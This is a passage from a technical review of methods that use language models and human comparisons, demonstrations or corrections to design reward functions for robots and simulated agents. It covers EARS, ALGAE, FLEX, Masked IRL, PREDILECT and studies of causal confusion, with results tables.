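- **Blood glucose.** The agent doses a diabetic patient with insulin. The health reward penalises unhealthy glucose levels and the amount of insulin. The cost reward counts money, charging for insulin and for the emergency care that low blood sugar can lead to. Both have an enormous penalty for death.
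- **Traffic.** The agent controls a group of automated cars on a highway. The speed reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The safety reward also penalises tailgating and harsh acceleration, and pays nothing if there is a collision.

The comparison is with direct prompting, where Gemini received either a realistic description, like one a careful person might write, or a privileged one, which another language model wrote after seeing the hidden reward's code. For the epidemic, the realistic description includes an instruction to "carefully balance" public health against the cost of lockdowns, while the privileged one specifies that an extra 1% of people critically ill counts as much as the strictest lockdown stage.

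EARS learned its weights from comparisons labeled in two ways. In one experiment, the labels came from the hidden reward, with either 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 with random errors following the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, Gemini labeled each pair by majority vote over three replies, using the same description as in direct prompting. The table shows Trajectory Alignment Coefficients, averaged over three runs, for four of the hidden rewards. In both middle columns, Gemini received the realistic description.

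| Hidden reward | Direct prompting | EARS, Gemini answers | EARS, hidden reward answers 2,000 noisy comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, basic | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Glucose, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The largest gain is on the health reward for glucose, from 0.27 with direct prompting to 0.85 with EARS. Direct prompting's results varied a lot, with a standard error of 0.29, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. The evidence is firmer with the privileged description, where direct prompting scored 0.21 and EARS scored 0.84.

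Direct prompting did surprisingly badly with the privileged description, which states that one unit of glucose risk counts as much as one unit of insulin. The likely problem is that a weight is only right for a feature on a particular scale. If Gemini writes a risk formula whose values are ten times larger than the hidden formula's, copying the one-to-one weighting makes risk count ten times too much. EARS avoids this problem by using comparisons to fit the weights to the features it actually has. This is a better argument for learning the weights than the general observation that language models are bad with numbers.

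The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning the weights, though, because EARS also uses a longer, structured conversation to design the features. Some of the improvement may come from better features. A clean test would prompt the model directly for only the weights, using the features EARS had written.

EARS did worse than direct prompting in several cases. When the comparisons were answered using the hidden reward, EARS scored 0.71 on the cost reward for glucose, against 0.79 for direct prompting with the realistic description and 0.84 with the privileged one. On the speed reward for traffic, it scored 0.90, against 0.94 and 1.00. The speed reward has only one term, so there is no trade-off to learn, and any weight EARS puts on another feature can only do harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the pattern as small losses where every method does well and large gains elsewhere.

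The worst result was on the safety reward for traffic. With the realistic description, direct prompting scored 0.27, while EARS scored about 0, no better than ranking trajectories at random. With the privileged description, which states the trade-offs, both scored about 0.2. If stating the weights hardly helps, the problem is probably how the features measure tailgating or smoothness.

On the political reward for the epidemic, EARS reached 0.73 when it learned from 2,000 noisy comparisons based on the hidden reward, but only 0.32 when Gemini made the comparisons from the privileged description. Direct prompting from that description did no better than chance. The features could evidently support a decent reward function, so the problem seems to have been Gemini's judgements about which epidemic was better under the description.

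The method still depended on the features that the model wrote. In a variant that skipped the conversation and used the raw observations as features, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the health reward for glucose, from 0.71 to 0.07 on the cost reward, and from 0.94 to about 0 on the basic epidemic reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule for choosing questions. Many raw observations are irrelevant to the objective, so the ensemble is uncertain about their weights. Its predictions vary widely for pairs that differ in those observations, and EARS uses its questions on those pairs.

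Asking about imaginary trajectories did not seem to require extra comparisons. With the same number of answers, EARS usually matched or beat a method that ranked real trajectories by the totals of their observed variables. It did so even though the other method's trajectories came from policies being trained on the hidden reward, which EARS had no access to.

The first of three limits on these results is that no human labelled the comparisons. A formula or Gemini answered every one, and nobody has yet asked a health official which of two lists of epidemic totals is better. When Gemini answers, a language model supplies both the features and the weights, and a later section discusses who is deciding in that case.

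Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train a policy on any of the learned rewards, so even a coefficient of 0.94 doesn't rule out a flaw that a policy would exploit during training.

The third limit is that the simulated labeller was unusually convenient for EARS. The hidden reward needs real states and actions, which imaginary runs don't have, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a substitute answer the comparisons. They fitted it to take feature totals and reproduce the hidden reward's ranking of the evaluation trajectories as closely as possible. Its answers therefore carried some information about the ranking that the test measures. They also reflected only what the features could express, whereas a real person would answer with everything they cared about in mind. The scores in the last column of the table are best read as what EARS can achieve with such a labeller. The experiment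 in which Gemini answers the comparisons doesn't have this problem.

### Halving the space of weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a related procedure with stronger guarantees, though they report no experiments. It also starts from a plain-language task description and ends with a weighted sum, but its first step is a workflow for people instead of a conversation between language models. They hope to eventually combine the procedure with an interactive system like EARS.

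The designer first lists everything they want, then asks why each item matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer repeats the question until the list contains only things that matter in themselves. Each of these then needs a measurable stand-in, such as the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars, or peak acceleration as a sign of collisions. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, the designer breaks it into parts that have one. If an agent could game a stand-in, the designer adds others, so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the desired behaviour.

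This tends to give more variables than anyone wants in a reward function, and many overlap. Shi and Knox remove the overlap with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward function, or if it has causes and all of them are covered. They then look for the lowest-cost set of variables that covers everything the designer asked for.

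Suppose a passenger's satisfaction depends on the trip's duration and on how much the car jerks, and the designer wants to account for both satisfaction and duration. Measuring satisfaction requires a survey and costs 10, while measuring jerk costs 2 and measuring duration costs 1. A reward function that includes satisfaction and duration would cost 11. One that includes jerk and duration costs 3 and still accounts for satisfaction, because it includes both of satisfaction's causes. For larger causal graphs, the cheapest set of features is the one that blocks every path from a root cause to a variable the designer asked for at the lowest total cost. This is the minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

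Shi and Knox assume that the designer can work out the causal relationships, and removing features is only as reliable as the resulting graph. If the passenger also dislikes being cold but the graph has no arrow from temperature to satisfaction, the method will drop satisfaction from the reward function, and the reward will no longer account for temperature. Even if the graph is correct and jerk and duration determine satisfaction, a weighted sum of the two may approximate it poorly.

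The last step fits the weights. As in EARS, the system makes up the outcomes it asks about, but it calculates the question directly instead of searching through random pairs. Take two features, minutes saved and dollars saved, with weights m and d between 0 and 1. Every possible pair of weights is a point in a square. Asking whether someone would rather save 10 minutes or 10 dollars cuts the square in half along the line m = d. If they choose the minutes, the half where m is larger remains. The next question should halve that triangle. A choice between 5 minutes and 10 dollars does this, along the line d = m/2.

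| Question | Answer | What a minute is worth | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes or $10 | 10 minutes | More than $1 | 1/2 |
| 5 minutes or $10 | $10 | $1 to $2 | 1/4 |
| 15 minutes or $20 | 15 minutes | $1.33 to $2 | 1/8 |

After ten questions, about a thousandth of the square remains. With more features, the square becomes a box with more dimensions, and each question cuts through a carefully chosen centre of the remaining region. Shi and Knox show that the number of questions needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Each question can use the round numbers that are easiest for the person to think about, because only the ratio between the two differences matters.

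They count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another, since the system never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled. But this also means the system can't detect a mistake. Suppose a minute is really worth 50 cents to someone who misreads the first question and picks the 10 minutes. That answer permanently rules out every value below $1 a minute. The person will then choose the money every time, and the estimate will approach $1, twice the true value. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model need more answers but can recover from a bad one. Repeating an early question now and then would be a simple fix, though it would lose some of the promised efficiency.

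### Rankings from the model and from people

Zeng and colleagues tried a similar division of labour two years before EARS, but without a human or a hidden reward to do the comparing. GPT-4 breaks a robot task into steps, lists what the robot should and shouldn't do at each step, and writes a reward function whose numbers are all adjustable. The numbers then change in a loop, which Zeng and colleagues call self-alignment:

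1. Reinforcement learning improves the policy under the current reward function.
2. A program samples five runs from the policy, and usually five older ones, and describes each run in text by its feature values at the last step.
3. GPT-4 ranks the runs from these descriptions, and the reward function ranks them too.
4. Where the rankings disagree, the program searches for new numbers that bring the reward function into line with GPT-4. It also includes some pairs on which they already agreed, so that the change doesn't break them.

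In one task, a robot has to open a cabinet drawer. The first reward function gave too much reward for reaching the handle and too little for pulling it, so the policy learned to stay in contact with the handle without opening the drawer. GPT-4 ranked runs with more pulling higher, and the loop raised the weight on pulling. If the reward function's ranking matches GPT-4's and the policy still fails too often, the program prompts GPT-4 to say which number in the reward function should go up or down. It takes only the direction of the change from GPT-4 and finds the amount itself.

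On a cube-picking task, GPT-4's first reward function led to a success rate of about 1%, while the adjusted version performed almost as well as a reward written by experts. On a chair-pushing task, success rose from 69% with fixed numbers to 84% with the full method. Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with Eureka on three tasks. On one of them, pushing a door open, their method reached 100% success with about 17,500 tokens, while Eureka used 1.3 million and never succeeded. The comparison puts Eureka at a disadvantage because it trained each policy for only five rounds before evaluating it, and these tasks take hundreds of rounds to show visible progress.

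The loop works without human judgements because these tasks have an obvious goal. GPT-4 can tell from a list of distances which of two runs left a drawer more open, and the simulator reports whether the robot succeeded. The descriptions cover only the last step of each run, so the method can't handle tasks where it matters how the robot moves, such as walking in an S shape or carrying coffee round a laptop.

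Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, wanted a four-legged robot to move in a way that looked "happy" or "scared" to a particular person. Engineers had already fixed the form of the reward, so the language model chooses five numbers to go inside the features instead of writing the features itself: a target speed, a target body pitch, and a score for each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding).

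The person describes a mood, and GPT-4 proposes several deliberately varied settings of the five numbers. The robot performs each one and the person ranks the performances. Ranking four gives six comparisons. The method then cuts the recordings into short segments and assumes that any segment of a higher-ranked performance beats any segment of a lower-ranked one, which produces many more comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all of these gives the final five numbers. The robot can use them immediately because its policy has already learned to follow any setting, so the study took each participant about 20 minutes.

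In simulation, an expert chose the true settings for five moods, and the researchers measured each method's average squared error against them. The error was 0.22 for the combined method, 0.46 for ranking performances with random settings, and 0.82 for GPT-4's settings without any ranking. With only four performances to rank, random settings often did worse than GPT-4's suggestion, because four random points rarely include one near the true settings. In this case the language model mainly helps by making the comparisons more informative.

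People's judgments agreed with the simulation. Eleven participants watched videos of the five moods and preferred the combined method's version 76% of the time. In a second study, five participants described their own moods and ranked the performances themselves, with nearly the same result (77%). They also tried correcting GPT-4 in words after seeing what the robot did. On a scale from 1 to 7, this raised the average rating only from 3.9 to 4.2, compared with 5.5 for the combined method. Describing how a nervous robot should trot is much harder than picking out a trot that looks nervous. The second study was small, though, and the method had to search over only five numbers. Clark and colleagues expect both proposing features and learning their weights to get harder as the list of features grows.

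They also tested something close to self-alignment, in which GPT-4 ranked its own proposals. In the study with eleven people, this was rated 3.9, the lowest of all the methods and below the 4.3 for GPT-4's unranked suggestion. A model's own rankings can help when success is clear-cut, such as whether a drawer is open or shut, but here they did not improve on the model's first proposal.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also has people choose what to measure. An annotator watches two videos of a robot setting a table, names the ways they differ, such as speed, carefulness or the formality of the setting, and picks a winner on each. A single neural network learns to score any video on any of these qualities given only the quality's name, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as the same quality when annotators use different words. The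 policy then learns to match a separate target score for each quality, so a user can ask for more of one without retraining.

Across four real and two simulated tasks, this approach beat methods that learn from success alone or from one overall preference by 38 percentage points. The list of qualities can also grow as the robot improves, with annotators moving from whether the plate arrived to where the fork went once the robot is good enough for that to matter. The drawback is that the measurements are no longer code that a user can read and object to, like the Python function that EARS writes for a change of lockdown stage. "Carefulness" is whatever the network has learned from the annotators' choices.

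## Finding missing, irrelevant and too narrow features from demonstrations and corrections

EARS writes its list of features before anyone compares two runs, and the comparisons can't change it. Other methods, several of them from one laboratory at MIT, revise the list as people demonstrate a task or correct a robot. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three ways a list can be wrong. It can lack something the person cares about, contain something they don't care about, or describe the right thing too narrowly. The home coffee robot's list can be wrong in any of these ways.

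Suppose the only feature in a robot arm's reward function is metres travelled, and a person guides the arm along a 6-metre route around a laptop instead of the 4-metre route past it. A penalty per metre makes the robot take the shortest route, and a bonus per metre makes it wander. Neither explains the person's choice, because the reward function is missing a feature for distance to the laptop.

Now suppose the features are metres travelled, seconds near the laptop and seconds near a fruit bowl, and that the bowl stood right beside the laptop in every demonstration. The two totals in seconds are then always equal, so inverse reinforcement learning, starting from equal weights, raises both penalties together. If a second near the laptop should be penalised as much as a metre, the laptop feature and the irrelevant bowl feature each get a weight of 0.5, which is half the weight the laptop feature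 should have. Someone then moves the bowl to the other end of the table. The penalty is now 1.5 for three seconds near the laptop and 2 for a detour of 2 metres, so the robot carries the coffee past the laptop.

A feature can also be right but too narrow. Someone who steers coffee away from a laptop probably wants to keep it away from all electronics. If the laptop is in a bag and a phone is lying on the table, every route scores 0 on "seconds near the laptop", and the robot carries the coffee straight over the phone.

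### Adding a missing feature

ALGAE, the method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, looks for missing features by comparing what the robot would do with what the person did:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning fits the weights of the current features to the demonstrations. At the start, the only feature is distance to the goal.
2. A planner computes the best trajectory under the resulting reward function.
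3. If that trajectory is close enough to a human demonstration, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, a prompt shows GPT-4o both trajectories, with a description of the scene and the features already on the list. It asks for the one feature that best explains why the human trajectory is better.
5. A second prompt asks for code that computes this feature. The feature joins the list, and the loop returns to step 1.

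When the reward's only feature is distance to the goal, the robot arm carrying coffee moves straight over the laptop, while the demonstration curves round it. GPT-4o might identify horizontal distance from the laptop as the difference. Once that feature has a weight, the arm goes round the laptop too. If the new trajectory tilts the cup but the person kept it upright, the next comparison shows the tilt. GPT-4o sees only the behaviour the weights lead to, which is easier to interpret than the weights.

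In the simulated arm experiments, each trajectory was a table of 97 numbers at each of 21 moments. The prompt made the task easier by describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and by naming the human and the laptop as the objects in the scene. The hidden preferences were to avoid the laptop, avoid the human, stay close to the table or keep the cup upright, so GPT-4o had few plausible answers to choose from.

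The table shows the normalised reward, averaged over three runs, when the arm had to reach goals absent from the demonstrations. Random trajectories scored between 0.36 and 0.39.

| Hidden preference | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists all features at once, demonstrations set the weights | GPT-4o sets the weights too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
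| Stay close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Avoid the human | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

ALGAE's lead on the laptop task is large, and it held when the laptop moved instead of the goal (0.93 against 0.54 and 0.61). On the human-avoidance task, ALGAE did no better than GPT-4o's complete reward function. In both prompting columns, GPT-4o saw only the task and the scene, and it tended to list many irrelevant features. Learning the weights from demonstrations did not make up for those features. On the laptop task, the learned weights did slightly worse than the weights GPT-4o chose, although the gap is only about one standard error. Learning the weights probably helps only when the feature list is short.

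The weak point is step 3. To decide whether the two trajectories were close enough, the simulated experiments compared them on the true features, which ALGAE was supposed to discover and a real robot would not have. A real robot could compare the trajectories on the features already on its list, but inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the feature totals match, so the loop might stop with the laptop feature still missing. Stopping at the right moment also keeps the list short, so part of ALGAE's advantage over prompting probably came from information that neither prompting method had. For a real robot, the paper suggests asking the person whether the behaviour is now right.

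ALGAE also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person gave three demonstrations each of fetching a watering can, watering a plant, and carrying a wet rag past a textbook. ALGAE beat GPT-4o's complete reward functions by a wider margin than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and GPT-4o's reward functions included the robot's position relative to every object in it.

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, replace the tables of numbers with pictures. The vision-language model gets an image of the demonstration, the simulator's code and a task description, and writes a complete feature list at once. After inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights, the model compares the feature totals of the demonstrations with those of the trained policy and revises the features. This comparison doesn't need the true features, but it can only show differences in features already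 on the model's list. On nine simulated tasks, ELEMENTAL outscored Eureka on eight, by 42.3% on average. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because Eureka produced no working reward function for it. ELEMENTAL also had five demonstrations per task, which Eureka doesn't use, and took longer, 168 minutes on average against 68. More tellingly, when the simulated ant had to run backwards instead of forwards, Eureka's score fell from 6.9 to 5.6 while ELEMENTAL's rose from 8.5 to 9.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the benchmark's published reward functions, which are less useful once the task changes.

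### Ignoring what doesn't matter

Language models can also remove irrelevant features. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), a program turns the camera image into a list of objects, and a language model picks out those that matter for an instruction such as "throw away the can". The robot receives a scene containing only those objects and learns by imitating demonstrations, without a reward function. It cannot mistakenly learn to avoid an object, such as a fruit bowl, that has been removed from the scene.

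Instructions leave things out. Few people who say "throw away the can" would add that the robot should walk round power tools. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) therefore look for pairs of demonstrations in which the behaviour differs a lot although the instruction picks out the same things in both. In one pair, a person steers a Spot robot straight across a shirt on the floor but round a drill. They tell GPT-4 that the behaviour differed between the two scenes, without describing how, and ask for preferences that would explain the difference, each with a probability. The robot trained this way also avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration.

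If no preference stands out, the program asks the person, which matters for preferences a language model has no way to guess, such as a favourite food. In a study with 12 people, participants found stating a preference in a sentence much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of features by hand, which Peng and colleagues call unsurprising. The evidence that GPT-4's guesses help is weaker. Across nine simulated tasks, robots tended to succeed more often with the guesses than with the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant on only four.

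Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, bring the same idea to reward functions. Their reward function is a neural network that takes an instruction and 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the positions of the laptop, the table and a human. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks the numbers that matter. During training, a program adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalises the network if its reward changes:

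L = L_demonstrations + λ Σ |r(state with noise in number j) − r(state)|,

summed over the unmarked numbers j at every step, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Deleting the unmarked numbers would be simpler, but then one mistake by GPT-4o could hide the laptop from the network for good. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark, and in simulation deletion did poorly with GPT-4o's marks while the penalty worked well. A network trained without either needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

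People often give vaguer instructions than "stay away from the laptop". When an instruction is only "stay away", Hwang and colleagues show GPT-5 the demonstration beside the shortest path between the same points and ask what the person was avoiding. GPT-5 answered correctly 76.4% of the time. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant were irrelevant, but it never left out a relevant one. Including an extra number is less harmful because it makes learning somewhat less efficient, whereas omitting a relevant one can make the preference impossible to learn.

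### From a laptop to electronics

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with features that are too narrow by relabelling the objects in a new scene, leaving the learned reward function unchanged. In its example, a person demonstrates packing a bag for an art class with a paintbrush, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person would want the clay. GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with the robot's default movements, sums up the intent in a phrase such as "pack art supplies", and judges whether each new object serves that intent. The program then treats the clay as a paintbrush and the other objects as distractors, and the learned reward function scores the result.

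Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects. They tested each task in scenes with none of the objects from its demonstrations, and counted how often the reward function picked the better of two trajectories. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it the intent.

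The substitution is all or nothing, however. If GIFT treats a phone as a laptop, a second near the phone is penalized as much as a second near the laptop, although nobody has said it should be. Amin and colleagues note that GPT-4o could rate relevance on a scale instead. They also warn that the model varies in how broadly it infers intent, and this changes which objects count. A hearing aid counts under "keep liquids away from electronics" but not under "keep coffee away from computers". GIFT doesn't estimate its confidence, so it can't avoid substituting when the right breadth is unclear.

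### Three edits from one correction

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, adds, widens and removes features. It starts from what people say when a robot gets something wrong, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The paper argues that such a sentence names what matters (the laptop) and suggests why (spills would damage it), while a single curved path is compatible with many feature lists. Words are less useful for determining how long a detour the robot should take to protect the laptop, but demonstrations provide evidence of this. FLEX therefore edits the features using corrections and refits the weights using demonstrations.

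In symbols, if F is the robot's current list, F* the list that the person has in mind and ℓ the correction, then

P(F* | F, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | F*, F) · P(F* | F).

FLEX gives all candidate feature lists the same starting probability, so that term cancels and the best list is the one that makes the correction most likely. Calculating that likelihood for every possible list is infeasible, so FLEX relies on GPT-4o's judgement instead. The formula leaves out the feature weights because FLEX assumes that what people say depends on which features are wrong, not on how much each one counts.

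GPT-4o makes its changes in a fixed order:

1. **ADD.** It judges whether the current list already covers the correction. If not, it names one new feature and writes the code.
2. **GENERALIZE.** It states the intent behind the correction in a sentence or two. Wherever the intent bears on a feature, it replaces the particular object with a broader property.
3. **MASK.** It goes through the features one at a time and answers 1 to keep a feature or 0 to drop it.

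ADD comes first so that GPT-4o can widen the new feature immediately, and MASK comes last so that GPT-4o evaluates each feature in its final form.

GENERALIZE depends on how objects are labelled. In the arm experiments, every object has a list of properties. The laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". GPT-4o uses the intent to widen "laptop" to "electronic" rather than "metal", but the wider feature will still miss the phone if nobody has labelled it as electronic. The example code in the prompts also averages over all matching objects, so a robot that learned its penalty with one laptop on the table would receive only a fifth of that penalty for passing over the laptop if four other electronic devices lay out of the way.

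The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid. In one version, the robot crosses a kitchen and must avoid a stove and a kettle, while the fridge doesn't matter. In the other, it must avoid lava and a swamp. Each of seven scenarios starts from a faulty feature list and needs a different combination of edits. For example, if the list contains distances to the goal, the stove and the fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove", GPT-4o should drop the fridge and widen the stove feature to cover all heat sources. The table shows normalised reward. The masking method starts from an exhaustive list and only removes features. The single prompt asks GPT-4o for the whole new list at once.

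| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Masking only | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

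Methods that can make only one kind of edit predictably fail when a scenario needs another, since the researchers built the scenarios that way. The single prompt is a more interesting comparison because it could in principle make any edit. Its scores are erratic, from 0.64 in the simplest scenario to 0.99 in a harder one, which is decent evidence that splitting the job into steps helps GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model may need less guidance.

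The edits are fairly reliable. In a separate test with 105 trials of each edit, ADD went wrong 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. The rewards in the table are better than this error rate would suggest, so some mistakes are probably harmless on a small grid.

The second experiment tested whether the list stays good as corrections pile up. A simulated arm carries coffee near electronics, a lit candle near flammable objects, or a bowling ball near fragile ones. Each task has five stages, and the objects on the table change between them. The coffee sequence goes like this:

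| Stage | On the table | Correction | What the list needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake by the user) | Adds the bowl |
| 2 | The bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Adds the laptop |
| 3 | The bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Drops the bowl |
| 4 | A phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | No change |
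| 5 | The phone alone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widens the laptop to electronics |

Stage 4 is the most instructive because the robot behaves perfectly even though its feature list is still too narrow. It avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop, so the user sees nothing to correct until someone takes the laptop away. A person who corrects only what they see cannot fix this kind of fault before it causes a mistake.

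The researchers scored the list from each stage on all five stages, to measure forgetting and readiness for later scenes. FLEX reached the true reward after one or two corrections and stayed close to it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. FLEX probably got there so early because GENERALIZE runs after every correction, and GPT-4o can guess from "Don't spill on my laptop" alone that the user means electronics.

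Twelve people then typed their own corrections, five in a row for each of FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they wanted, and for not disturbing things that were already right. Compared with the masking method, FLEX was rated significantly higher only for understanding. Ratings for ease of use and collaboration did not differ significantly. Participants saw the robot's current trajectory beside a target trajectory and had to describe the difference, so their corrections did not express their own preferences. The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations from experts on a physical arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

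Nobody has yet run the whole loop on a physical robot, with a person watching it move, correcting it and watching again. Participants saw only simulated movements, because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. According to the paper, GPT-4o's common sense also works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. For example, if an owner has a waterproof phone and worries only about the laptop, the robot would still detour around the phone, and the owner would have to notice and object. FLEX also misses corrections about degree. If someone says "stay *even further* away from the laptop", the "even further" has no effect because the laptop is already on the list.

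### Asking about neglected features

A feature can be on the list and still have the wrong weight because the person neglected it while demonstrating, as when someone carrying coffee forgets a bystander. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person doesn't care about the neglected feature and gives it little weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* finds such features with a method developed in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026).

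The method relies on how much each feature's total varies across demonstrations. Suppose that in three demonstrations the arm spends 0, 4 and 2 seconds near the laptop, while the cup's total tilt is 10, 11 and 10 degrees. The tilt barely changes, so the person was evidently attending to it. The variance of the laptop totals is 4, but that number means little by itself because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and others who ignore it, record how much the totals vary in each case, and check which case the real demonstrations resemble.

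They do this for every possible set of neglected features and choose the most probable set. Eight features already give 256 sets, so GPT-5.2 first removes features that a typical person would not think necessary, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the remaining features with a fixed template, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives more demonstrations with the laptop in mind.

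The two batches of demonstrations need different treatment, because the person attended to different things in each. The fitting therefore adds a factor β for each feature to the maximum-entropy formula, exp(R(τ)):

exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(τ) + …),

where each β represents how much attention the person gave to that feature. If β is 0 for the laptop, the demonstration has no influence on the laptop's weight. In the first batch, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others, and in the second batch it is the other way round.

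In simulation, ten demonstrations neglected one or two features, and up to five more demonstrations followed. Asking about the detected features recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. Neglecting height above the table did little harm at first, because trajectories that were good on the other features tended to be good on height too.

The results with people were mixed. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm by hand after one of three prompts: a bare request for demonstrations, a view of the robot's current attempt at the task, or an explanation that named the neglected feature. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the detection step. On a scale from 0 to 1, normalised reward rose by only 0.021 after an explanation, and fell by 0.018 after a bare request and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The gain also depended on the β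 values. Without them, reward fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the same β values in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

The explanation is still useful because it justifies those β values. People who had just watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was neglecting, so a learner would have been wrong to assume they were attending to it. The explanations did not significantly reduce the participants' workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred the bare request.

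The robot can only ask about features that are on its list and that GPT-5.2 considers necessary. Someone with an unusual reason for keeping the cup away from the apple would never get the question.

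## Turning people's stated reasons into reward terms

A comparison shows which of two routes a person prefers, but not why. FLEX instead asks people what the robot did wrong. Other methods keep the comparison and ask for the reason, or replace the comparison with a comment.

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model assigns reward to something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour, such as the fruit bowl that stood beside the laptop in every demonstration. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it under conditions that favoured the reward model. They used three simulated tasks with a known true reward: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated varied trajectories by making an expert policy act at random part of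 the time. They then used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons per task without error, and trained a small neural network on the labels. The network's inputs contained enough information to infer the true reward.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
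| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

The feeding task shows how this happens. Let d be the signed distance from mouth to spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward favours a small |d| on either side. In nearly all the trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| and −d are equal, and the network learned something close to −d. When the spoon is 15 cm behind the head, −|d| is −15 but −d is +15, so the robot moved the spoon behind the head.

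In the reaching task, faster arms happened to do slightly better in the training data, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed. The policy then spun the arm much faster than in any of the comparisons, which made the bonus large. Removing joint angles and speeds from the inputs helped a lot, but it didn't help with feeding, where the network had learned the wrong reward for a quantity that does matter. On the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger network was enough, but adding a hand-written feature for "has scratched" greatly improved the policy.

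Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training any policy. They recommend repeating the RLHF loop instead, which would let the labeller see the spinning arm.

### A sentence with each choice

In Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, the person chooses between two short clips of a robot and can then type why. One participant wrote that the preferred robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". The sentence affects the reward in four steps:

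1. GPT-4 receives the sentence, a short description of the task and a fixed list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. For each feature that the sentence mentions, it returns a sign (whether the robot behaved well in this respect) and a level (high or low). Here it returned "distance to human, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low".
2. A program computes the features at every step of the preferred clip.
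3. The program finds the stretch of that clip where the robot was furthest from people and the stretch where it was slowest. Both signs are positive, so it marks both stretches as good.
4. The reward model, a neural network, trains on the comparison as usual, but with extra terms that raise its output in good stretches and lower it in bad ones.

In words, the new loss is

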